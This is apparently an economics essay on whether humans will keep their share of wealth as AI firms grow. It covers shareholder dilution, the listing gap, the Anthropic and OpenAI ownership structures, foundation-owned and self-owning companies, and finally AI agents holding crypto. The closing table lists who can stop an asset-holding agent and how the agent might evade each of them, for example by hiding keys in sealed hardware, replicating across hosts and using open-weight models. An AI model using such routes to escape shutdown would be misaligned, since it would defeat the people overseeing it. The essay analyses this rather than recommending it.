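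Buybacks are already in this figure, because a buyback lowers the market's total value without lowering the price of the remaining shares. Bernstein and Arnott found that new shares had outweighed buybacks in almost every period except the late 1980s. They wrote partly to refute the belief that buybacks had become large enough in the 1990s to cancel the dilution. Philip Straehl and Roger Ibbotson (2017) later counted buybacks as payouts alongside dividends and still found that payouts per share had grown only about as fast as productivity, while total payouts across all companies kept pace with GDP.

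The effect compounds. Suppose existing firms reinvest everything, but new firms make the total value of all firms grow 2 percent a year faster than the value of existing firms. An owner who never buys into a new firm keeps 1/1.02<sup>50</sup>, or about 37 percent, of her original share after 50 years. At 4.1 percent, the rate in the war-damaged countries, she would keep 13 percent.

The two percent dilution is based on dividends per share, which leave out what investors can earn by reinvesting, so it describes only shareholders who spent their dividends. American shareholders who reinvested them did much better, earning 6.7 percent a year, twice the growth rate of GDP. Over 50 years at those rates, a reinvested fortune would have grown fivefold relative to the economy, though part of the return came from investors paying more for each dollar of profit. The dilution is therefore not evidence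 that new companies left savers behind.

The two methods also agree less closely than they seem to. The 2.3 percent from American share prices matches the dividend method's average for seven countries, but the dividend method gives 2.7 percent for the United States. Companies may also have paid out a smaller part of their profit by the end of the century. If the payout ratio halved over 100 years, dividends per share would grow 0.7 points a year more slowly without any dilution. The share-price method avoids this problem, but when an old private company lists its shares, its full value counts as dilution. If all American shares were worth $75 trillion, Anthropic's listing alone would have added 2 percent.

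Bernstein and Arnott suggested that fast technological change could dilute shareholders as badly as war had, by making existing equipment obsolete. They offered this as an analogy, and it is a doubtful one because inflation and expropriation also hurt shareholders in the war-damaged countries. But if AI eliminated wages and profits rose towards all of national income, profits per share might outgrow the economy for decades despite a steady flow of new shares.

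### Gains that investors cannot buy in advance

Once a new company lists, any investor can buy its shares, but by then the price includes the gains made so far. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012) model this problem in *Displacement risk and asset returns*. In their model, companies make different products, and innovation adds new products that compete with the old. This competition reduces the profits of existing firms and the value of older workers' skills. Part of the gain from new products goes to innovators who have just entered the economy.

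Existing investors would like to insure themselves by agreeing in advance to share in newcomers' gains, but they can't because the newcomers are not yet there to make the agreement. In a hypothetical example, investors own 100 products worth $1 each, and innovators then add 25 more. Competition cuts the value of every product to 90 cents, so the investors' holdings fall from $100 to $90.

If the newcomers own all 25 new products, the old investors have 90 dollars out of 112.50, or 80 percent. They can buy the newcomers' companies, but only for the full 22.50 dollars, which would not win back the lost share. If the old investors' own companies had invented 15 of the 25 new products, they would have 103.50 dollars, or 92 percent. They would be richer than before but would still have lost some of their share.

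Gârleanu and colleagues use this risk to explain some long-standing patterns in share returns. Companies likely to own the new products offer some protection against displacement, so investors accept lower average returns on their shares. The model also helps explain why shares in general have returned so much more than safe assets. This is modest evidence for the model, since economists have several other explanations for the same patterns.

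Each of Anthropic's seven founders kept shares worth more than $18 billion at the top of the company's first proposed price range, according to Business Today. Nobody could have bought a claim on that money before the company existed. But the founders together held only about 9 percent of the company, so investors and staff received most of the gains.

### Whether humans can own a slice of everything

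In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge expects this problem to defeat human investors as a group. Millidge thinks they can't keep their share of an AI economy by indexing, which means buying a small slice of every company, if growth comes mainly from new entrants. An index fund holds the companies that are already large. Even in Silicon Valley today, nobody can buy into every start-up. Ordinary savers may own a few through a pension fund that invests in a venture capital fund, but they pay fees at each step.

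He adds that many new firms hardly need investors. Early industrialists often borrowed enough for one factory or mine and built the rest out of its profits, and successful websites later did much the same. Founders can also demand better terms when capital is plentiful and few people can run the new kind of business. Landowners could take almost all of a tenant farmer's surplus because they knew what a field would yield, but they didn't know what a factory would yield.

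Anthropic partly fits this description. By Mowshowitz's account, it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. But it rents most of its computers, so someone else has to pay for the machines, and Business Today reports that it has promised to spend more than $450 billion on computing by 2030. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also bought shares in Anthropic, so anyone with an ordinary index fund already owned a little of it indirectly.

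Staying indexed can also move prices against the investor. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell by more than 2 percent on the day Anthropic closed up 17 percent. The economist Mohamed El-Erian thought investors had sold other shares to make room for Anthropic's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. However, a scandal at Nvidia and fears of an AI bubble may explain much of the fall.

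One reader replied to Millidge that humans would probably keep most of their capital if they could build aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues its owners' goals, without making it less competitive. The reader argued that these AI agents would know as much as any independent AI and have no interests that conflict with their owners'. In Millidge's comparison, this would be like an aristocracy with 90 percent of the capital having 90 percent of the industrialists working devotedly to enrich it.

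This is a good reply, and it applies to more than picking investments. An aligned agent could also found new companies, and its owner would then hold the founder's stake. Humans as a group would already own these companies, so they would not need to index them. However, the reply does little for people who own no agents, and it assumes that alignment puts agents at no disadvantage. If independent agents were better at founding companies, they would still capture gains that no human could buy in advance.

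### Who receives the founders' gains

Dilution moves wealth between humans when a company sells underpriced shares to human investors, gives shares to its staff, or loses customers to a human founder's start-up. It moves wealth away from humans only when the recipient is ownerless, for example if a company sold underpriced shares to an ownerless firm, or if an AI system founded a company and kept the founder's stake. Selling shares to an ownerless firm at a fair price leaves human wealth unchanged, but human shareholders lose some of their voting power.

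Founders' gains can be added to the share equation. Let *d* be the yearly gains from founding companies as a fraction of all wealth, over and above the money invested in them, and let *a* be the part of those gains that goes to ownerless entities. If humans consume a fraction *c* of their wealth and everyone earns the same return, the human share *h* changes each year by

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = d\,(1-a-h) - c\,h\,(1-h)$$

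The table sets *d* at 2 percent and starts with humans owning almost everything.

| Founders' gains going to ownerless entities | Human share after 50 years, no consumption | Long run, no consumption | Long run, humans consume 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | almost 100 percent | almost 100 percent | 67 percent |
| One tenth | 94 percent | 90 percent | 53 percent |
| Half | 68 percent | 50 percent | 23 percent |
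| All | 37 percent | 0 | 0 |

Human founders' gains protect the human share of wealth, just as wages protect the share held by Pasinetti's workers. Humans who consume 3 percent of their wealth a year would eventually lose their entire share if they received none of these gains, but would keep two thirds if they received all of them.

The 2 percent in this table is probably too high for an ordinary economy, because Bernstein and Arnott's figure includes shares that companies sold at a fair price, which bring founders no gain. With *d* at half a percent, the human share would settle at 17 percent even if every founder were human. AI might raise *d* by making it easier to invent products and start companies, but that would help humans only if enough of the founders were people or worked for people.

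## Growth held in private companies

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion by the time it listed its shares. If the fastest-growing companies stay private until most of their growth is over, ordinary savers may earn less than the founders, staff and rich investors who own those companies.

### What a listing gives savers

A listed company has to publish its accounts, and anyone with a brokerage account can buy its shares at a public price. People whose retirement plans hold an index fund may own a little of most large listed companies without choosing any of them. A private company chooses its shareholders, who often need its consent to resell. American rules largely limit its share sales to institutions and to people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have a net worth of more than $1 million, excluding their home.

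Suppose a company's value grows from $1 billion to $1,000 billion without it issuing new shares. If it lists at $10 billion, 99 percent of the increase comes after the listing, and a saver who buys on the first day ends up with 100 times her money. If it lists at $900 billion, 10 percent of the increase comes after the listing, and she gains 11 percent. Amazon was close to the first case. It listed in 1997, three years after it was founded, at a value of about $440 million.

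### The American listing gap

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2015), in *The U.S. listing gap*, found that the number of companies listed on American exchanges rose from 4,775 in 1975 to a peak of 8,025 in 1996, then fell to 4,102 by 2012. In the 71 other countries they studied, listings grew by 28 percent after 1996.

The three economists estimated how many American companies one would expect to be listed, given the pattern in other countries. Countries tend to have more listed companies per person if they are richer and if their laws do more to stop insiders from enriching themselves at other shareholders' expense. Leaving out some lesser terms, their equation is

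$$\ln L = a_t + 1.26\,S + 0.64\,\ln Y$$

where *L* is listed companies per million people, *a*<sub>t</sub> is a constant for each year, *S* is an index of legal protection and *Y* is GDP per person. A country 10 percent richer than another should have about 6 percent more listed companies per person. For 2012 the model predicts 9,538 American companies, so 5,436 were missing.

*Are there Too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?* (Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the US listing gap at 7,162 companies in 2023, when 4,315 companies were listed. The United States then had 12.9 listed companies per million people, compared with 24.5 in other developed countries.

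The size of the gap is a rough estimate. The model explains only about half of the variation in listings, and its prediction for 2023, nearly 11,500 companies, is 43 percent above the 1996 peak. But the fall since 1996 comes from counting listed companies, so it doesn't depend on the model.

If companies had joined and left the exchanges at the average rates of 1975 to 1996, the gap would have disappeared. Doidge and colleagues attribute 54 percent of it to too few new listings and 46 percent to too many departures. Mergers accounted for 4,957 of the 8,327 departures between 1997 and 2012. A shortage of start-ups doesn't explain the shortfall in new listings. If start-ups had gone public at the same rate as before 1997, about 13,600 companies would have listed over those years, but only 4,535 did.

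The decline seems to have stopped more than a decade ago. Ritter, in *The Number of Operating Companies Listed on Nasdaq and the NYSE*, uses a narrower definition and counts a peak of 7,451 American companies in 1997, 3,631 in early 2013 and 3,657 at the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026, 208 companies sold shares to the public for the first time, according to the SEC (2026), the federal securities regulator. They raised over $137 billion, of which $75 billion went to the rocket maker SpaceX. The total was about five times as much as in the first half of 2025, while the number of companies rose only 16 percent.

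A count of companies is also a poor measure of what savers can own. The total value of listed American companies tripled between 1996 and 2023, from $16.5 trillion to $49.0 trillion in 2023 dollars. When one listed company buys another, shareholders still own both businesses. Savers lose access when a buyout fund takes a company private. Doidge and colleagues report that such funds have made over a fifth of acquisitions in almost every year since 2003.

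### Why companies stay private

Companies used to list because they needed money from public investors. In 1996 Congress made it easier for private companies to raise money across state lines and for private funds to accept more investors. Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa found that private funding grew afterwards. *Follow the assets* questions whether the listing gap is real but agrees that companies now go public when they are older, partly because they can get private equity capital.

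Executives more often blame regulation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 imposed expensive rules on listed companies, but the gap opened in 1999 and had reached 2,677 companies by 2002. Researchers at Columbia Business School attributed only 7.3 percent of the decline in new listings to regulatory costs, according to The Daily Upside's *The number of publicly listed companies has halved since the 90s*. A 2012 law that relaxed the rules for young companies had no lasting effect on the gap. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, is nevertheless trying deregulation again. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027.

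A third explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in intangible assets such as software and unpublished research. Outsiders find these hard to value, and publishing details about them can help competitors. This probably matters a good deal for AI companies, but intangible assets have grown in other rich countries too, so this growth can't easily explain why the United States differs.

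Large companies also buy start-ups that might otherwise have listed. Xiaohui Gao, Jay Ritter and Zhongyan Zhu argued in 2013 that a small company can often get its product to market faster by selling itself to a larger one. Weak enforcement of American competition law may have made such purchases easier. The start-up's later growth belongs to the buyer's shareholders, who include ordinary savers if the buyer is listed.

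### Whether private investors earn more

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel call the movement of growth into private companies the "privatization of returns." They calculate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They note that the sultan of Oman could buy a direct stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while people saving through an ordinary retirement account could not.

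Trammell and Patel expect the trend to continue. Large investors can afford to investigate a company whose value lies in secret technology, so they will pay more for its shares than small investors would. Also, if wealth became extremely concentrated, companies would have little reason to bear the costs of listing to reach everyone else's small savings. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could reverse the trend by making intangible assets easier to value or small savings easier to pool. They also suggest that governments could help reverse it by easing the rules for listed companies or taxing private companies more heavily.

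The 19 percent figure covers all closely held companies outside finance, including old family firms, so much of it has little to do with start-ups. Savers who can't invest in private companies also lose nothing if private investors pay full price for the shares. Those investors own the failures as well as the successes, and they pay high fees.

The evidence on private funds' returns after fees is mixed. Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan found in 2014 that American buyout funds had beaten the S&P 500 by more than 3 percentage points a year. Venture capital funds, which back start-ups, did better than listed shares in the 1990s and worse in the 2000s. Ludovic Phalippou found in 2020 that private equity funds had earned their investors about the same as listed shares since 2006, while the funds' managers had collected an estimated $230 billion in performance fees.

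Even a lasting advantage of 3 percentage points would add less than that to most investors' overall returns, because few put everything into private funds. If listed shares earn 7 percent and a rich family keeps 30 percent of its wealth in funds that earn 10 percent, the family earns 7.9 percent overall. After 50 years it has about 1.5 times as much as if it had owned only listed shares. The gap could be much wider for investors who get into the best venture funds, since a few companies produce most of the gains.

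Large investors' advantage has also varied over time. Josh Lerner, Antoinette Schoar and Wan Wongsunwat found that university endowments earned far more from private equity in the 1990s than other institutions did. Berk Sensoy, Yingdi Wang and Michael Weisbach later found that this advantage disappeared for funds raised between 1999 and 2006. In the 2023 financial year, American endowments of more than $5 billion earned 2.8 percent, while those below $50 million, which hold more listed shares, earned 9.8 percent. The largest endowments still had higher returns over the previous ten years.

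People who are not rich also have stakes in private companies, through pension funds and government investment funds. CalPERS, which manages pensions for about two million Californians, aims to keep 17 percent of its assets in private equity. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, bought into Anthropic in 2025. Teachers may not see much of the gain directly, because a traditional pension depends on salary and years of service. A large gain may instead reduce what teachers and taxpayers contribute later.

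### Who owns the leading AI companies

By December 2026 the public could buy shares in most of the leading American AI developers, but the most recent to go public had done so at enormous valuations.

| Company | Status in December 2026 | Value at listing | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Listed in 2004 | $23 billion | Funds, founders and the public |
| Meta | Listed in 2012 | $104 billion | Funds, Zuckerberg and the public |
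| SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026 | Listed in June 2026 | $1.77 trillion | Musk, funds and the public |
| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion | Investment funds, Amazon, Google, staff and founders |
| OpenAI | Private | None yet | Its foundation, Microsoft, staff and other investors |

The figures for SpaceX and Anthropic come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The smaller Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

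OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It has cut the amount and the valuation since September because investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

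OpenAI's difficulty suggests a limit to the privatization of returns. A software company with few expenses can stay private indefinitely, but AI companies need huge numbers of computers. Anthropic chose to list even though it had spent little of the money it had raised. It had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

Most of Anthropic's gains nevertheless came before the public could buy shares. The table uses the $83 offer price, the total raised in the November sales, and Mowshowitz's figure for how much earlier investors had invested.

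| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Value at the offer price, counting staff options | 1,500 |
| Money raised in November | −118 |
| Money from earlier investors | −141 |
| **Gain to private holders before the listing** | **1,241** |

Buyers in the public offering gained about $16 billion on the first day, roughly 1 percent of all gains so far. Many of those buyers were institutions. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for individuals. That is at most about $16 billion of the $81.3 billion base offering, or 1 percent of the company.

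The private holders' gains are mostly on paper. Many existing shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and the founders must wait up to a year. Truist studied 32 of the largest listings ever and found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50 percent at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). If Anthropic's shares fell to half the offer price, people who bought in November would lose half their money, but the earlier holders would still be about $550 billion ahead.

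Index fund holders already had an indirect stake in Anthropic through Amazon and Google, whose holdings are worth more than $100 billion each, according to The Tech Portal. Together, those holdings are worth over 12 times as much as the shares set aside for individuals. But among American households, according to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of listed shares and the poorer half own 1 percent. If households held Amazon and Google in those proportions and nobody else owned any, the richest 1 percent would have $108 billion of a combined $200 billion stake in Anthropic, and the poorer half would have $2 billion.

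### What would lower the human share

Private ownership makes some people much richer than others without reducing what humans own together.

Concentration of human wealth among the rich might slow the fall in the human share, because the rich tend to consume a smaller fraction of their wealth. Suppose half of human wealth belongs to people who consume 4 percent of their wealth a year, and half to people who consume 1 percent. Humans then consume 2.5 percent overall, and their share takes about 184 years to fall from 99 percent to half. If the thriftier group held 90 percent of human wealth, the average would be 1.3 percent and the same fall would take about 353 years.

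Private companies can lower the human share of wealth only if something other than a person ends up owning stakes in them. An AI-run company might fund its growth from its own profits and never sell shares, or a founder might give her shares to an entity that has no owners.

Large transfers out of private hands may come soon. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which at the offer price would be more than $100 billion. If they give it to foundations, it will no longer have individual owners, and whether it still counts towards the human share will depend on who benefits when it is spent.

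## Companies owned by foundations or by themselves

Foundations in northern Europe have controlled large companies for more than a century, and these companies are the closest thing to a test of the argument. No owner spends a foundation's capital on personal consumption. If that were enough to make capital grow faster, foundation-owned companies should have outgrown other companies.

### How a foundation owns a company

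An industrial foundation is a nonprofit with no owners or members that holds a controlling stake in a business. Usually the company's founder gives it her shares and writes a charter that fixes its purpose, and neither she nor her heirs can take the shares back. The foundation's board typically elects its own successors (Thomsen 2018, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*). In Denmark a government agency makes sure the board follows the law and the charter, but cannot intervene in business decisions. Most charters combine preserving the company with a charitable purpose, which the foundation funds from dividends.

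Thomsen estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5 percent of Danish employment, half of the country's research and development, and 70 percent of the value of its stock market. The last figure includes shares that ordinary investors own in those companies. Thomsen and Rose (2004) put the foundations' own holdings at about a sixth of the market in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*.

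The table gives rough figures for three well-known foundations. The Danish figures are for 2024 and the German ones for a typical recent year.

| Foundation | Share of capital | Share of votes | Income from the company | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation (medicines) | 28 percent | 77 percent | About 14 billion kroner in dividends | About 10 billion kroner in grants, largely for research and health |
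| Carlsberg Foundation (beer) | About 30 percent | About 75 percent | About 1 billion kroner in dividends | Several hundred million kroner, largely for research and art |
| Robert Bosch Stiftung (car parts and appliances) | 94 percent | None | 100 to 200 million euros | About the same, on health, education and international relations |

A body separate from the foundation holds most of the votes at Bosch. Thomsen thinks this is because the foundation's home state exempts foundations from tax only if they stay out of management.

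The Novo Nordisk Foundation had assets of roughly 1 trillion kroner at the end of 2024, so it spent about 1 percent of its wealth that year. If humans consume 3 percent of their wealth a year and earn the same return as the foundation, the share equation implies that the ratio of the foundation's wealth to theirs grows by 2 percent a year. But the foundation's return depends heavily on Novo Nordisk, whose shares have lost more than half their value since their 2024 peak.

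### Profit and growth

Thomsen and Rose compared 20 listed Danish companies under foundation control with 151 others from 1996 to 1999. The foundation-controlled companies did no worse on any of four measures: stock returns, risk-adjusted stock returns, market value relative to assets, and return on assets. The two economists recognize that the stock returns are weak evidence, because investors may already have paid less for shares in companies they thought badly governed. Foundation control also had almost no correlation with the growth of a company's assets (−0.03).

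Later studies with more companies found slower growth. *The Performance of Danish Foundation-Owned Companies*, a working paper by Børsting, Kühn and colleagues (2014), covered nearly all such companies in Denmark outside finance. *Foundation ownership and firm growth*, by Block and Fathollahi (2022), matched 204 foundation-owned companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with 204 others of similar size in the same industries. The table shows average yearly growth in sales.

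| Companies compared | Foundation-owned | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2000–2012, all | 4.8 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Denmark, larger companies only | 7.1 percent | 9.2 percent |
| Denmark, smaller companies only | 3.4 percent | 6.3 percent |
| Germany, Austria and Switzerland, 2010–2019 | 3.9 percent | 7.2 percent |

Block and Fathollahi estimate that foundation-owned companies grew 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than other companies, after adjusting for age, debt, profitability and other differences. The gap was 1 point in the middle of the growth distribution and 4 points near the top, with no clear gap among slow growers. Foundation-owned companies therefore seem to miss out mainly on very rapid growth. This matters for shares of wealth because a few very fast-growing companies account for much of the wealth that new businesses create.

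The Danish results are less clear for large companies. Børsting and colleagues conclude that foundation ownership is associated with slower growth at companies of all sizes, but their adjusted estimate for large companies is a gap of only 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they weighted companies by size, which is more relevant to shares of wealth, the gap nearly disappeared. So the evidence is consistent with foundation-owned capital growing as fast as other capital, but not faster.

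The growth equation suggests why low consumption has not made these companies grow faster. Foundations don't want to lose control, so they are reluctant to let their companies issue shares or take on much debt. In the Danish study, foundation-owned companies had 1.7 kroner of debt for each krone of equity, against 2.9 at other companies. A lower *f*, the money they raise from outside, may therefore cancel out what they gain from a higher *b*, the retention ratio. Carlsberg's charter used to require the foundation to keep a majority of the company's capital. The foundation relaxed this rule in 2007 so that Carlsberg could sell enough shares to buy part of a large British brewer.

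It is also doubtful that foundation-owned companies retain more of their profit than other companies do. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, studied 296 listed companies worldwide from 2001 to 2020. Those owned by foundations appear to have paid out a larger fraction of their profit than the others, although they also spent more on plant and equipment. A foundation that supports laboratories and museums needs a steady income, much like a family that owns a company.

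These studies measure the growth of companies, but a foundation can also put its dividends into other stocks and bonds, as Thomsen and Rose point out. If it spent little enough, its wealth could grow faster than households' wealth even if the company it owns stagnated. None of the studies tests for this.

### Longer lives

Foundation-owned companies last longer. In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found that Danish ones had higher survival rates, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Thomsen says that industrial foundations live five times as long as other types of companies. That figure is easy to over-interpret, because a company that merges with a rival also disappears from the register, even though its factories and staff carry on under another name.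 A foundation that refuses to sell avoids this kind of disappearance.

The long lives and ordinary growth of foundation-owned companies fit Dutta and Radner's model, in which cautious firms outlast profit maximizers without taking over the economy. They give Pueyo's argument much less support. If foundation-owned companies hold 10 percent of all corporate capital and grow by 4.8 percent a year while others grow by 6.7 percent, the foundation-owned share falls to about 4 percent after 50 years. Better survival could offset the slower growth only if failures destroyed an extra 1.8 percent of the other companies' capital each year. That is a high rate, since creditors of a failed company usually sell its equipment to somebody who goes on using it.

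If the two groups grow at the same rate, as the size-weighted Danish figures suggest, even a small survival advantage would gradually raise the foundations' share, but far more slowly than the argument about AI firms implies. With an advantage of 0.2 percent of capital a year, foundation-owned companies would take about 1,100 years to go from 10 percent of the total to half.

### Who gives a company to a foundation

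Founders choose which companies to give away, so a simple comparison between foundation-owned companies and others can mislead in either direction. A founder whose business is failing has little reason to create a foundation for it, which makes foundation ownership look more profitable than it is. Foundation-owned companies also tend to be older, averaging 68 years against 51 for the others in Schröder and Thomsen's sample, and mature companies often grow slowly whoever owns them.

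Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies earned 12.1 percent on their assets, compared with 10.0 percent for other companies. They doubt that selection explains the difference, because the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average and no founder can foresee profits that far ahead. But the 44-year average is partly a result of selection, because the sample leaves out foundations whose companies collapsed decades ago and those that sold their stakes.

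A better test is to follow companies as their ownership changes. Thomsen's review describes a 2015 study he did with Johan Kuhn of companies that switched to foundation ownership. After the switch, the companies' performance was statistically no different from that of similar companies that had not switched. This suggests that foundation ownership does little to help or hurt performance, though a small study could easily miss a difference of a percentage point or two.

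Foundations also paid for part of this research. Børsting and colleagues and Schröder and Thomsen both acknowledge support from the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations. This calls for some caution about the favourable findings on profit, but it makes the finding of slower growth somewhat more credible, because the funders are unlikely to have wanted that result.

Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies do better when their management is more distant from the foundation's. They suggest that a more distant foundation treats its company roughly as a profit-seeking outside owner would. If so, the foundations that do best financially may be the ones that behave most like ordinary shareholders.

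### Companies that own themselves

The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen went further in a 1986 book, *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, imagining a company that buys back all its own shares, leaving no shareholders, and then replaces its managers and workers with computers. The company still owns property and makes contracts, although it no longer contains any people. Dan-Cohen wanted to show that organizations are more than the people who make them up, but his company is also almost exactly the ownerless firm in Pueyo's argument.

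It is hard for a company to become its own sole owner through ordinary buybacks. Suppose a company worth 100 dollars earns 10 percent a year and spends all its profit on its own shares at a fair price. After 50 years it has bought more than 99 percent of them. The remaining shares are together worth 100 dollars, because their holders own the whole company, so the company would have to give up everything it has to buy them.

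The company can get around this by borrowing. If it borrows 100 dollars at 8 percent, it can buy every share at once. If it then goes on earning 10 percent, reinvests everything and lets the interest accumulate, its assets exceed its debts by 207 dollars after 20 years, and nobody owns the difference. The old shareholders received full value and the lenders are owed theirs, so people have missed out only on the returns above the interest rate. However, few lenders would lend a company's entire value with no shareholders to absorb the first losses.

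The Japanese economist Katsuhito Iwai described a route that needs no such loan. He argued in 1999 that a corporation is both a person, which owns things, and a thing, which shareholders own, so in principle it can own itself. If the law prevents this, two companies can hold a majority of each other's shares. Twelve companies can do the same less conspicuously if each buys 5 percent of each of the others. The group then holds 55 percent of every company's shares, and the managers can protect one another from outsiders. Iwai used this to explain the groups of allied companies that dominated Japanese business after the Second World War.

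A ring like this takes control away from outside shareholders but leaves them with the economic claim. Dividends on the 55 percent only move money between members, so all dividends that leave the ring go to the outsiders, who hold the other 45 percent. They may wait a long time for dividends, though, because they can't outvote the managers. The capital would become ownerless only if the ring bought out the outsiders, which at a fair price would again cost the group's entire value.

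Company law limits these arrangements without ruling them out:

- In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a company cannot vote treasury shares (its own shares that it has bought and kept), nor shares in it that belong to a subsidiary it controls. After a company redeems shares, at least one share with full voting power must remain in other hands.
- Germany generally stops companies from holding more than 10 percent of their own shares.
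- In Japan, if one company holds a quarter or more of another's votes, the second cannot vote its shares in the first. Iwai's ring of 5 percent stakes stays well below that limit.

The one remaining voting share in Delaware could belong to a nonprofit, so the rule does not guarantee a human owner.

Some firms have operated without shareholders for generations. Many Norwegian savings banks had none, and representatives of depositors and other groups chose their directors. Thomsen cites a study by Øyvind Bøhren and Morten Josefsen, who found that these banks earned 0.88 percent on their assets between 1985 and 2002, compared with 0.32 percent at banks with shareholders. The gap was clearest during the banking crisis of 1988 to 1992, when the savings banks' caution helped them. Evidently a firm can be well run without owners. But these banks were accountable to people, unlike Dan-Cohen's company,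 and many of them later reorganized under foundations.

### The American limit on foundations

Industrial foundations are rare in the United States because Congress made them nearly impossible in 1969. A private foundation, together with its founder, the founder's family and certain other insiders, may generally hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. A foundation that exceeds the limit owes a tax of 10 percent of the value of the excess, and 200 percent if it doesn't sell the excess in time.

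Congress had found foundations that looked more like business empires than charities. One controlled 26 corporations, including a newspaper, a radio station, several banks and three large hotels. Legislators worried that the managers of such foundations cared more about beating competitors than about charity, and that untaxed owners gave their companies an unfair advantage. Thomsen reports a further argument, that foundations would let their companies retain too much profit. The legal scholar Joel Fleishman later examined this argument and rejected it, because foundations have expenses of their own and may want dividends as much as anyone. The European evidence mostly supports him, but an AI-run foundation with few expenses might let its companies retain too much profit, as Congress feared.

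In 2018 Congress created an exception, largely for the foundation that owns the food company Newman's Own. A foundation may now own all of a company's voting stock if it received the shares as a gift. The founder's family may not run the company or control the foundation's board. The company must also give its net operating income to charity within 120 days of the end of each tax year, except for reasonable reserves for the needs of the business. A company under this exception therefore can't reinvest all its profit, although its managers have some discretion over how much to keep in reserve.

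The founders of the clothing company Patagonia avoided the limit in 2022 by giving its voting shares to a trust and its other shares to a type of nonprofit that the limit does not cover.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The 1969 limit doesn't apply to public charities either, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the business and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

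The stake has shrunk since then, as OpenAI has sold new shares. Even 20 percent would be worth $250 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation the company was seeking in late 2026, which would make the foundation one of the richest charities in the world. It has promised to spend $25 billion, mainly on health and protecting society from AI risks, but has set no deadline. In March 2026 it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.4 percent of a $250 billion stake. As a public charity, it doesn't have to spend 5 percent of its assets each year, unlike a private foundation.

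At that rate of spending, the foundation's wealth would grow almost as fast as the company's value per share. The foundation is probably the closest thing in the AI industry to the slow-spending, ownerless capital that the argument predicts. However, it lacks the distance from the company that Hansmann and Thomsen recommend, since all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect. Because OpenAI pays no dividends, the foundation has to sell shares or find other donors to fund its grants, and larger grants would shrink its stake faster.

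The foundation's directors are people, and its legal purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Money they spend on medical research still serves human beings, as the Danish foundations' grants do. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue the directors if they abandon that purpose, but a decision to spend slowly would be much harder to challenge.

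## Software organizations and AI agents that hold assets

No shareholder owns the OpenAI Foundation, but people direct it. Software can also hold money, and some AI programs already pay some of their own bills. In principle, such a program could keep earning, saving and investing after everyone with a claim on it had died.

### Wallets, smart contracts and DAOs

A crypto wallet is essentially a secret number called a private key. A blockchain is a shared record, kept by many computers, of how much money is at each address. Anyone with the key to an address can send its money elsewhere. A bank has to check who its customers are, but a blockchain only checks the key, so a program can use a wallet as easily as a person can.

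A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, holds money and pays it out under conditions written in its code. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that keeps its common funds in smart contracts. Despite the name, people make most of the decisions. Members usually vote with tokens, much as shareholders vote with shares, and the code carries out the payments they approve.

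Suppose an AI agent translates documents and charges in stablecoins, tokens that their issuer promises to redeem for a dollar each. In one month it takes in $1,000, pays $300 to the company whose language model it uses, and pays $100 for a server. The remaining $600 stays at its blockchain address, and no bank is involved. To make the $600 grow, the agent has to lend it, invest it, or spend it on computing power that brings in more customers.

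Several kinds of people and firms can still stop such an agent.

| Who | What they can do | How the agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone else with the key | Take the money | Keep the key in sealed hardware that its operators can't read |
| Hosting firm | Switch off the server | Run copies at several firms |
| Model provider | Close the account | Use a model that anyone can download |
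| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the tokens | Hold bitcoin or ether, whose prices swing widely |
| Exchange | Refuse to change crypto into dollars | Buy only from sellers who accept crypto |

An agent that took all these precautions would be hard to stop, but it would probably have a weaker model, higher costs and fewer suppliers than its competitors.

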